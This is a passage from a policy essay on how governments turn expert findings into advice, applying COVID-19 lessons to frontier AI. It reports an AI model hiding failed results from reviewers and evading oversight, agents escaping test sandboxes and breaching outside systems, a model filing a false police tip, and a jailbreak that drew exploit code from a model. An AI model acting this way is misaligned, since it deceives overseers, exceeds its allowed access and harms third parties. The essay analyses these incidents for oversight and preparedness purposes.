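The Vaccine Taskforce, which Vallance proposed in spring 2020, faced a harder problem because it had to spend money before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had long invested in medicines, led it and reported to the prime minister. By the end of the year the taskforce had ordered seven vaccines of four different types. If each had a one-in-four chance of success and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.75^7, or about 87%. The outcomes weren't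 fully independent, because most of the vaccines targeted the same protein. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to approve a vaccine and begin a vaccination programme, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

The taskforce had one clear goal, a large budget and people who could read trial data and negotiate with manufacturers. It was also lucky that Bingham turned out to be very good at the job. The government had appointed her without an open competition while her husband was a Treasury minister, which is how governments usually end up with someone unsuitable.

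Economic support for workers and businesses shows that a clear goal helps outside science too. The Institute for Government's *Decision making in a crisis* praises the chancellor's measures because they had clear objectives and officials worked closely with the people who would use them. It contrasts them with a wider response that lacked a long-term strategy and used evidence poorly.

### The government's response to the inquiry

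Ministers responded to the inquiry's first report in January 2025. Markson (2025) writes in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that they agreed "broadly" with the proposals but avoided creating the independent statutory body for emergency preparedness that Hallett considered most important. Such a body could have told Parliament when a plan rested on one untested assumption, as the influenza plan did.

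The UK Government (2026) responded to the second report on 25 March. Chief scientific advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will now observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. The government also plans a central taskforce in the Cabinet Office to coordinate strategy and data during long crises. It tested parts of this design in a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025.

The government was more cautious about the rest. Officials promised to refresh SAGE's existing register of experts and to update the selection process during 2026, but they described open calls for applicants as a longer-term ambition because assessing applicants takes work. By 2027 they will update the terms for participants and write guidance on when to compensate employers whose staff give a lot of time. Hallett wanted scientific, economic and social advice published routinely unless there was a good reason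 to withhold it. The government said it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, left wider disclosure to the judgment of whoever is in office, and made no specific commitment on economic advice. Some flexibility is sensible, but leaving disclosure to the government of the day also allowed the secrecy of early 2020.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Governments need independent measurements of frontier AI, as they did of COVID-19, but these are harder to get. From April 2020, the Office for National Statistics could test randomly chosen households to estimate how many people were infected, and it needed only the householders' consent. For frontier AI, the comparable facts are what unreleased models can do and how often agents break their limits inside a lab, and the labs hold this information. A government that copied SAGE exactly would have excellent scientists who still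 needed a company's permission to see the data. Companies can also use lawyers and commercial secrecy to restrict access, and models, unlike the virus, may behave differently when tested.

Edmunds's evidence about lockdown also applies to AI. AI advisers may assume that no minister would order a lab to withdraw a popular model, and so never work out what that would involve. Ministers should tell them to study it anyway. They also need economists from the start, because a hazardous model, unlike the virus, is a product that businesses, and perhaps hospitals, depend on.

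Hallett's remedy for narrow membership works less well for frontier AI. SAGE could recruit from dozens of universities, and an academic epidemiologist had no financial stake in the virus. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so recruiting more experts may add conflicts of interest as well as points of view. Publication also needs more care, because SAGE's minutes could not help the virus spread, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker.

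The successes of the COVID-19 response are hard to copy for frontier AI. One large trial showed that dexamethasone works, and that result has held for years, but a finding about one AI model may not apply to the next. Vaccine manufacturers and the government both wanted an effective vaccine as soon as possible. An AI lab has good reasons to want a safe model, but it also loses money for every week that a government delays the release.

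A dangerous AI model should be easier to contain than COVID-19 if it runs only on its developer's computers, because the government can contact the company, which can cut off access within hours. Lockdown required about 67 million people to change how they lived, and its effect on hospitals took weeks to appear. Once a model's weights are public, the government can't recall them and can only try to slow their spread, as it did with the virus.

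## Turning findings into advice and checking its accuracy

Ministers rarely read technical reports. They read a one- or two-page summary, often between meetings, and it can leave out a lot. During COVID-19, SAGE's consensus minutes often omitted minority views and how confident the scientists were, either of which might have changed a minister's decision.

### A one-page format

A useful page of advice has six parts. The example below is invented, apart from the evidence, which comes from AISI's published results.

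| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Question | By 1 July 2027, will anyone be able to download a model that can break into a typical hospital network without human help? |
| Evidence | Two closed models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run. At hacking, recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. |
| Likelihood and confidence | Likely (65%). Moderate confidence, because the lag comes from only two open-weight models and the test network had no defenders. |
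| Main dissent | One of our network specialists says 35%, because she expects labs to stop releasing the weights of their best models. |
| Options | Pay for overnight monitoring in hospitals, disconnect their oldest machines, or wait for a test on a copy of a hospital network in March. |
| What would change our view | The next two open-weight models trail by more than nine months, or the March test fails. |

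The wording of the question deserves the most debate. Evidence could prove an answer wrong if the question names a definite event and a date, but not if the question is "Is this model dangerous?" The minister should agree to the wording before work starts, which also gives the adviser a chance to say that a different question matters more.

The third entry contains two separate judgments. The 65% is the chance that the event happens. "Moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence is, and so how far the 65% might move as more evidence arrives. Someone tossing a fair coin can say 50% with high confidence, while an adviser who says 50% about an untested model could move to 90% after one good test. American intelligence analysts are instructed not to combine the two judgments in one sentence.

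### Advising on facts and choosing policy

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles for scientists. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in the decision. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers, and an issue advocate argues for one policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies with the evidence on each and leaves the choice to the decision-makers. Pielke accepts all four roles but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a policy they favour as if it followed from the science. For example, a tester who describes a borderline result as alarming because they want to delay a model's release is a stealth advocate.

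Pielke thinks an arbiter is enough when people broadly agree on their goals and the facts are fairly certain. Neither is true of frontier AI, so on his account ministers need brokers.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, had already questioned whether anyone can find the line between facts and policy. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals and medicines, and found that officials and scientists kept negotiating which questions counted as scientific. They had reasons to move the line, because opponents find it harder to attack a decision that looks like pure science. Values also enter earlier than Pielke's scheme suggests. The amount of evidence needed to call a chemical carcinogenic depends partly on whether one worries more about false alarms or missed dangers.

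Jasanoff is right that the line between science and policy is negotiated, and AI testing has plenty of examples. Testers who call a safeguard "adequate" have already decided how many failures are acceptable. The line can still be useful if advisers write down where they drew it. An adviser could tell the minister, "We counted the safeguard as failing if more than one attack in a hundred succeeded. You may want a stricter limit." The minister can then change the limit without disputing the measurements. Choosing which options to leave out is also a policy decision, so the advice should name any option that officials dropped because they assumed the minister would reject it.

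### Tying probability words to numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

British intelligence assessments now use a fixed scale.

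| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A scale helps only if readers have it in mind. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which use a similar scale. Readers took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word, so advisers should always print it there.

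Numbers also preserve information that words like "likely" lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) took nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and rounded them to a few broad categories, as such words do. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Most of the tournament's questions were settled within about a year, however. It is less clear that anyone can tell 60% from 70% for an event with no precedent, so giving a range is more honest in those cases.

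### Structured expert elicitation

The number has to come from somewhere, and a meeting is a poor source because people defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Structured elicitation collects judgments in a fixed order:

1. Pick perhaps six to twelve people with different backgrounds, including someone who doubts the prevailing view.
2. Have each of them answer alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, with reasons.
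3. Show everyone the answers without names, and let them argue about the reasons and about what they took the question to mean.
4. Have each person answer again in private.
5. Average the second answers, and report the spread as well as the average.

A stricter version, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, adds test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. Experts who do well on these get more weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) checked this on 33 professional studies by using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. On a combined measure of accuracy and precision, weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the 33. The weighted answers were much more precise, though a little less reliable about how often the truth fell within the stated range. (Cooke was assessing his own method, but the data are public and other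 people have analysed them.)

Test questions about AI are easy to write because labs release new results all the time. An institute could ask its experts in January to predict a dozen scores due by March, then give more weight to the longer-term forecasts of those who were more accurate. Each round takes a few days of each person's time, so the method suits the few judgments on which a large decision depends.

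### Challengers and written dissents

An appointed challenger, or a red team if there are several, argues against a draft conclusion before it reaches the minister. ("Red team" can also mean people who attack a model's safeguards.) Charles Schwenk (1990) reviewed laboratory experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed prompted better thinking than people assigned to disagree. So the head of an institute should give the role to a colleague who already has doubts, and to somebody else only if there is no such colleague.

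Challengers can be wrong too. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, "Team B", review the secret evidence on Soviet forces. The organisers picked people who were more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the agency was. Team B found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines and took this as a reason to think the Soviets might already have deployed one, but nobody ever found it. A challenger needs full access to the evidence, a deadline and the same scrutiny as everybody else.

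A written dissent goes to the minister with the main advice, in the dissenter's own words. The October 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons included two dissents that proved correct. The State Department's analysts did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which knew most about uranium centrifuges, thought Iraq had probably bought its aluminium tubes for something other than centrifuges. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that they were the government's centrifuge experts.

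This case shows what a dissent can preserve, but people remember it because the dissenters were right, and plenty of other dissenters have been wrong. No controlled study seems to have tested whether written dissents improve the final answer. Still, a dissent takes only half a page and leaves a record that somebody can score later. The dissenter should say what evidence would settle the disagreement.

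### AISI's letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter of 29 November 2026 is the most prominent advice on frontier AI that any government has published.

The letter's first argument is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. AISI's directors wrote that labs already use AI to help build their next models, and that there is "evidence that this is accelerating development" (reported by Self, 2026, in *Burnham*). Much of the evidence came from the labs. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) lists two of their figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A German summary, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), adds that the average OpenAI researcher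 now directs almost six working days of agents' work per day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The letter also cites METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed.

The second argument concerns safety methods. According to Faisal, the directors told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. AISI's own test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports their concern. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. These results matter because labs are likely to rely on models to check other models, since people cannot read everything that agents do. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform.

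Together, the arguments lead to the letter's main judgment that AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the directors "remain highly uncertain".

#### How the letter expressed certainty

The letter clearly separates what AISI knows from what it fears. The directors stated as fact that labs are using AI to build models, and hedged only about what might follow. But Sherman Kent would have had trouble interpreting the main judgment. "Could" fits any probability above zero, and "highly uncertain" might mean that the chance is near 50% or that the evidence is thin. A prime minister might reasonably respond differently to a 10% chance than to a 60% chance. The sentence also gives no date, and a reader can't tell whether "we" means the whole institute or its two directors.

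With invented numbers, the sentence could have read: "We think it likely (55–75%) that by the end of 2027 at least one leading lab will say it cannot reliably check its AI agents' research. Our evidence is weak, and our staff's estimates ran from 30% to 90%." This version covers less than the original, and AISI may have thought that any number would look falsely precise or take over the headlines. Those are real drawbacks. But the range of estimates would have shown Burnham how much AISI's staff disagreed, and somebody could have checked the forecast in 2028.

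The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self. If they are right, waiting for proof is a bad plan. Their claim is also hard to test, because months without clear evidence would not count for or against it. AISI could address both problems by specifying earlier signs in advance, such as AI leading half of a lab's research, or models missing more violations with each release.

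#### How Burnham used it

Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and had also been talking to AISI, so the letter probably put in writing advice he had already heard. He asked AISI to publish it. Number 10 put out its own announcement on the afternoon of 30 November, and the letter ten minutes later.

The Straits Times reported that Burnham read out the main judgment, with its hedge intact, to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He said it was not "all doom", but also told the MPs, in his own words, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him at the same hearing as saying "we're at the tipping point". The story also changes AISI's "highly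 uncertain" to "not certain", which is a good deal stronger. This hedge began to weaken within hours, whereas the Southwood report's "most unlikely" lost its qualifications over several years. Anyone could see the difference because Number 10 had published the letter.

Burnham's policy announcements went well beyond the letter's findings. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It also commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in mid-December. AISI, which had been describing a problem, will now draft part of the government's answer. Its expertise makes it a sensible choice to draft technical standards, but somebody else should judge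 whether they work.

#### Critics

Philip Ball, a science writer, attacks the credibility of this kind of warning. His September essay *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Another essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the industry has imposed. Ball was not writing about AISI's letter, but his objection partly applies to it, because labs supplied several of the figures and a lab that wants investors and recruits has reasons to look as if it is moving fast. The objection does not apply to AISI's own tests, and it applies only weakly to METR's estimate, which outsiders made using data from Anthropic.

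Others object to the policy. President Trump dismissed international guardrails in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Both men could accept every measurement in the letter and still hold these views, so better evidence from AISI would not answer them.

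### Keeping score

Whether AISI's judgment is any good will become clear only if somebody compares its forecasts with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For *N* yes-or-no questions, with forecast probability *f* and an outcome *o* that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

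Zero is perfect and one is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version counts both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

Suppose two advisers answer the same five questions:

| Question | Happened? | Adviser A | A's squared error | Adviser B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.0400 |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 0.0100 | 70% | 0.0900 |
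| 3 | No | 90% | 0.8100 | 60% | 0.3600 |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 5 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.0400 |
| Mean | | | 0.17 | | 0.12 |

Both advisers leaned the right way on four of the five questions and the wrong way on question 3. A was closer than B on the other four, but B has the better score because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Five questions are far too few to judge anyone, since if the event in question 3 had happened, A would have had the better score, 0.006 to B's 0.08. A testing body needs dozens of settled forecasts before its score means much, so it should make many small forecasts, such as whether the next open-weight model will pass a certain test by June.

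Governments can check the accuracy of real advice. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts' probabilities matched events well, and when they were off, they were usually too cautious.

The score is almost the same for an adviser who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and one who gives it 10%, in every year that it does not happen, although a government should plan very differently for the two. The score can also penalise a warning that prevents the event it predicts. If AISI says that a model will probably cause a serious attack and the lab then withdraws it, a simple score would count the warning as a mistake. Advisers can avoid this second problem by giving a separate forecast for each option and scoring only the forecast for the option the minister chose.

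### How well people have forecast AI

Ball has a point about predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train radiologists.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, however. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% by June 2022, and it solved about 50%.

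The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a larger comparison. In 2022 it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about several AI milestones. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four milestones an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems achieved that July. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Some people did expect such fast progress, so Number 10 slightly overstates the surprise when it now says that models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected". But a minister who had consulted either group would have planned for slower progress.

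Experts have also overestimated how much AI tools help. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with the AI tools of the time and some without. Machine-learning experts predicted that the tools would save 38% of the time, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial suggests that people who underestimate AI test scores may still overestimate how soon higher scores make a difference to someone's work. An adviser should forecast test scores and effects on work separately.

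AISI has also had to correct itself. It first found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that figure to under five months, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Task length grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times if it doubles every five. A department that planned its defences around the first figure would have prepared for about half the growth. AISI deserves some credit for publishing the change, since a body that measures something that changes this fast will often have to revise its numbers.

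### Signs of poor judgment

It may take years to build up enough scores to judge an advisory body. In the meantime a minister or a parliamentary committee can look for these signs:

- Nobody revisits old forecasts. Ask for a yearly list of what the body predicted and what happened, including the embarrassing ones.
- The errors all point the same way. A body that has been too low five times running should have adjusted by the third.
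- Its claims cannot turn out wrong, because they have no date or rely on words like "could" and "potentially".
- It sounds equally sure about everything, whether it has tested a model for two months or two days.
- Dissents never appear. A group of experts who agree on every question about frontier AI probably all think alike, or have learned to keep quiet.
- The findings always suit the sponsor, or the body itself. AISI's letter helped Burnham make the case for his G20 plans, and it came soon after a Budget that put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and cyber defence. One convenient finding proves little, since the truth is sometimes convenient. It would be more worrying if a committee went through three years of AISI's findings and found none that had made trouble for a minister.

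## Preparing emergency advice for an AI crisis

A round of structured elicitation takes days, and a forecast may take a year to score. When an AI system is already doing damage, a minister may have only a few hours to act and can use only the experts and legal powers arranged beforehand. Events in 2026 tested those arrangements. American officials forced two leading models offline on a Friday night, governments learned of runaway agents weeks or months late, and long-established agencies had to assess new weaknesses in cryptography.

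### The night Mythos and Fable went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to trusted organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

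According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government learned of the finding when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that every lab's frontier models worried him. On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m. a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls, which required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

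Officials were also worried about foreign access. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release.

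The evidence about the jailbreak was thin. Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. On 12 June, officials most needed to know whether Fable gave attackers anything they couldn't get from models still on sale. A competent team with the Amazon report could have got a rough answer that evening by trying the same prompts on other models.

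The government had such a team in CAISI (now CAISSI), whose director had heard a briefing on the model's abilities. But the team's tests seem to have had little influence, as Transformer reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave a different impression at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying that the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but the published account of the hearing doesn't include CAISI's findings.

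Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The government had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This let officials act within a day, but it removed the stage at which another department might have asked to see the test results.

CAISI had more influence on the reopening. Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official as saying that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as not good enough. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department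 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong in general but weak on this one point. The administration had paused CAISI's public reports that month, so outsiders can't check what CAISI found.

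A pause of a day or two would have been defensible, since a government does not need certainty to take a precaution. But officials chose a remedy that affected every user, and they do not seem to have decided in advance what would end it. The models stayed off for nearly three weeks. According to early press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible.

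### Incidents that governments heard about late

American officials acted on Fable within a day of hearing about it. Governments found out about most of the summer's runaway agents only afterwards, when they had nothing left to decide.

Narayan described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September in more detail than ministers usually give. Agents had used a previously unknown flaw to leave a sealed test environment and had entered real systems, and in one case hundreds of them coordinated for several days. Testers had told some models that they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build Britain's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. But the statement did not cover which incidents labs have to report or whether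 those requirements are adequate, which Chi Onwurah's committee had asked about three days earlier in its House of Commons letter.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In a smaller incident in July, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

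Neither incident seems to have done much damage. A more harmful one would have had the same two or three months to spread, because an emergency committee can't meet about an event it hasn't heard of. Narayan could assess only the incidents that somebody had disclosed. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

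European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data. Labs should have at most 72 hours to report that one of their agents has entered someone else's system, and at most 24 hours if the system belongs to a hospital, a utility or a government. The first report can be a few lines long. The deadline only starts when the lab notices the breach, so labs should also have a duty to monitor their agents while they run. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of noticing it.

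### Why the cryptographers were ready

Two sets of AI findings about cryptography became public within a week of each other, and it is easy to mix them up.

On 30 November Anthropic itself published the first set, which consisted of four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) before the end of the month. The panel concluded that the attack did not break the two American standards, expected the attack to improve, and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST, which sets those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained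 confident in the standards.

The second set concerns cryptography that people already use, and the details are secret. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms.

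The public record shows that NIST took three days to respond to the lattice papers. The agencies' speed on the secret findings is harder to judge, because nobody has said publicly when the labs told Washington about them. Still, the agencies agreed on what the discovery was and told network owners what to do, which is much more than American officials managed in the first days of the Fable affair.

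They had several advantages. The NSA and GCHQ, the British agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre, have employed mathematicians for generations. GCHQ's mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. A mathematical proof is right or wrong regardless of who checks it, while the AI industry has no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. The United States and Britain already had secure ways to share secrets of this kind. NIST had also published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so a remedy was available.

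A drawback of this arrangement is that the public has to take the agencies' word for the secret findings. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it has its own reasons to keep some weaknesses secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research. Their joint statement did not announce a pause.

An AI testing body can't acquire decades of experience by next summer, but it can copy the rest fairly soon: labs that report to the government first, a secure channel to allies, and remedies worked out in advance.

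### What to arrange before a crisis

First, a government needs written criteria for convening its experts. These might cover three events: a lab reports that an agent has reached an outside system, a test finds a capability above a threshold set by ministers, or an attack shows signs of AI use and nobody can identify the attacker. A duty officer should be able to convene the group at any hour for any of these events, without asking a minister. Jassy's warning reached the White House during a call about something else. Future warnings should go to a single telephone number answered by a scientist.

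The group also needs a chair, known to everyone in advance, and a deputy. In Britain the government's chief scientific adviser chairs SAGE and could chair this group too. The head of AISI would be a poor choice, because AISI is likely to be the main technical witness and was responsible for one of the summer's incidents. One of Axios' sources said Washington brought far more agencies into the talks on Fable than one would expect for a single technical problem. A named chair can keep the meeting small. IFP wants CAISSI to have the power to advise senior officials directly, which would at least guarantee its testers a place in the meeting.

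About ten core members should already have security clearance, and each should know whose questions they will answer. They need a way to communicate without ordinary email or video calls, which an intruder may be monitoring. The labs need access to the same channel. Officials should test it every month, because people forget passwords and change jobs.

Getting company data quickly takes legal preparation. In June the American government had a legal tool for stopping a model, although Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the tool was "on very shaky legal ground". But CAISI had no power to make a lab hand over its logs. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend that officials plan now for compulsory information sharing and testing, in case voluntary cooperation fails. Until a law requires labs to share this information,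 a government can sign a standing agreement with each lab that lists which records the lab will provide in an emergency, who can release them at night, and how many hours they have to do so.

Rehearsals show which of these arrangements have been planned but not put in place. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, they faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The responses they preferred for an attack by China, terrorists or a rogue agent were incompatible, so they wanted to know the source before anything else. They also wanted people who could analyse an AI model quickly, backup systems for essential services, and a plan written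 before the attack.

The scenario was extreme, and a role-play can show what people wish they had but not whether it would work. Other exercises have been less extreme. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day workshop on AI and national security co-hosted in March 2025 by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises that include companies and nonprofits, and a review after every real incident. At least one exercise a year should start without warning on a weekend, and officials should time each lab's response.

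### Surge capacity

A government needs far more people in a crisis than in an ordinary week, and it can't keep them all on the payroll. To add skilled people within hours or days, it needs surge capacity, which means experts and contracts it has arranged in advance. The most detailed plan for AI is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

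IAPS describes seven crises that it thinks could plausibly happen within two to five years:

- A public model pieces together classified information from open sources.
- A military warning system starts to raise false alarms and hides its reasoning.
- A foreign state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that helps to protect the power grid.
- An agent built for espionage escapes during a test and spreads.
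- Hackers steal a model with strong biological abilities and post it online.
- Somebody gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
- A drug company's agent designs a toxic compound and tries to have it made.

A milder version of the fourth crisis occurred within eight months, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. IAPS also lists the skills each crisis would require. All seven lists include people who test models and attack their safeguards, so a government that can keep only a short list of outside experts should start with them.

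Ordinary hiring is much too slow for a crisis. IAPS found that even the fast American routes take three to six months, and each has restrictions. One excludes people from companies, another forbids outsiders to do work that regular staff already do, and a third doesn't let an agency share the cost with the expert's employer. Top-secret clearance with access to intelligence can take more than a year. Agencies might also compete for the same few people, because no one keeps a shared list of experts.

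The report's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get security clearances in advance, train together, and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up. They would have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. A 2026 presidential memorandum has since ordered an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. The reserve will take time to fill because members must wait for clearance.

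Standby contracts are quicker to use if they are signed before the crisis. IAPS suggests adding crisis clauses to existing contracts and keeping some experts on retainer under what it calls "zero-hour" arrangements. Contracts avoid some obstacles to hiring, but IAPS doubts that they would fill every gap. They are probably the best place for a small country to start, because a reserve corps needs its own staff and training.

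A reserve has to be several times larger than the team it supplies. Suppose the government wants 20 extra people within a day, half the reservists can leave their work that quickly, and a third of those have a conflict of interest with the lab involved. The government then needs 20 / (1/2 × 2/3) = 60 people on the list. Those 20 will spend most of the first day learning what has happened, so the in-house team has to handle the first hours alone.

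### When the experts work for the labs

Most of the people who could advise a government in an AI crisis work for AI companies or own shares in one. IAPS points out that these experts won't want to sell their shares for a few weeks' service, and that a lab may refuse to lend its best people when it needs them most.

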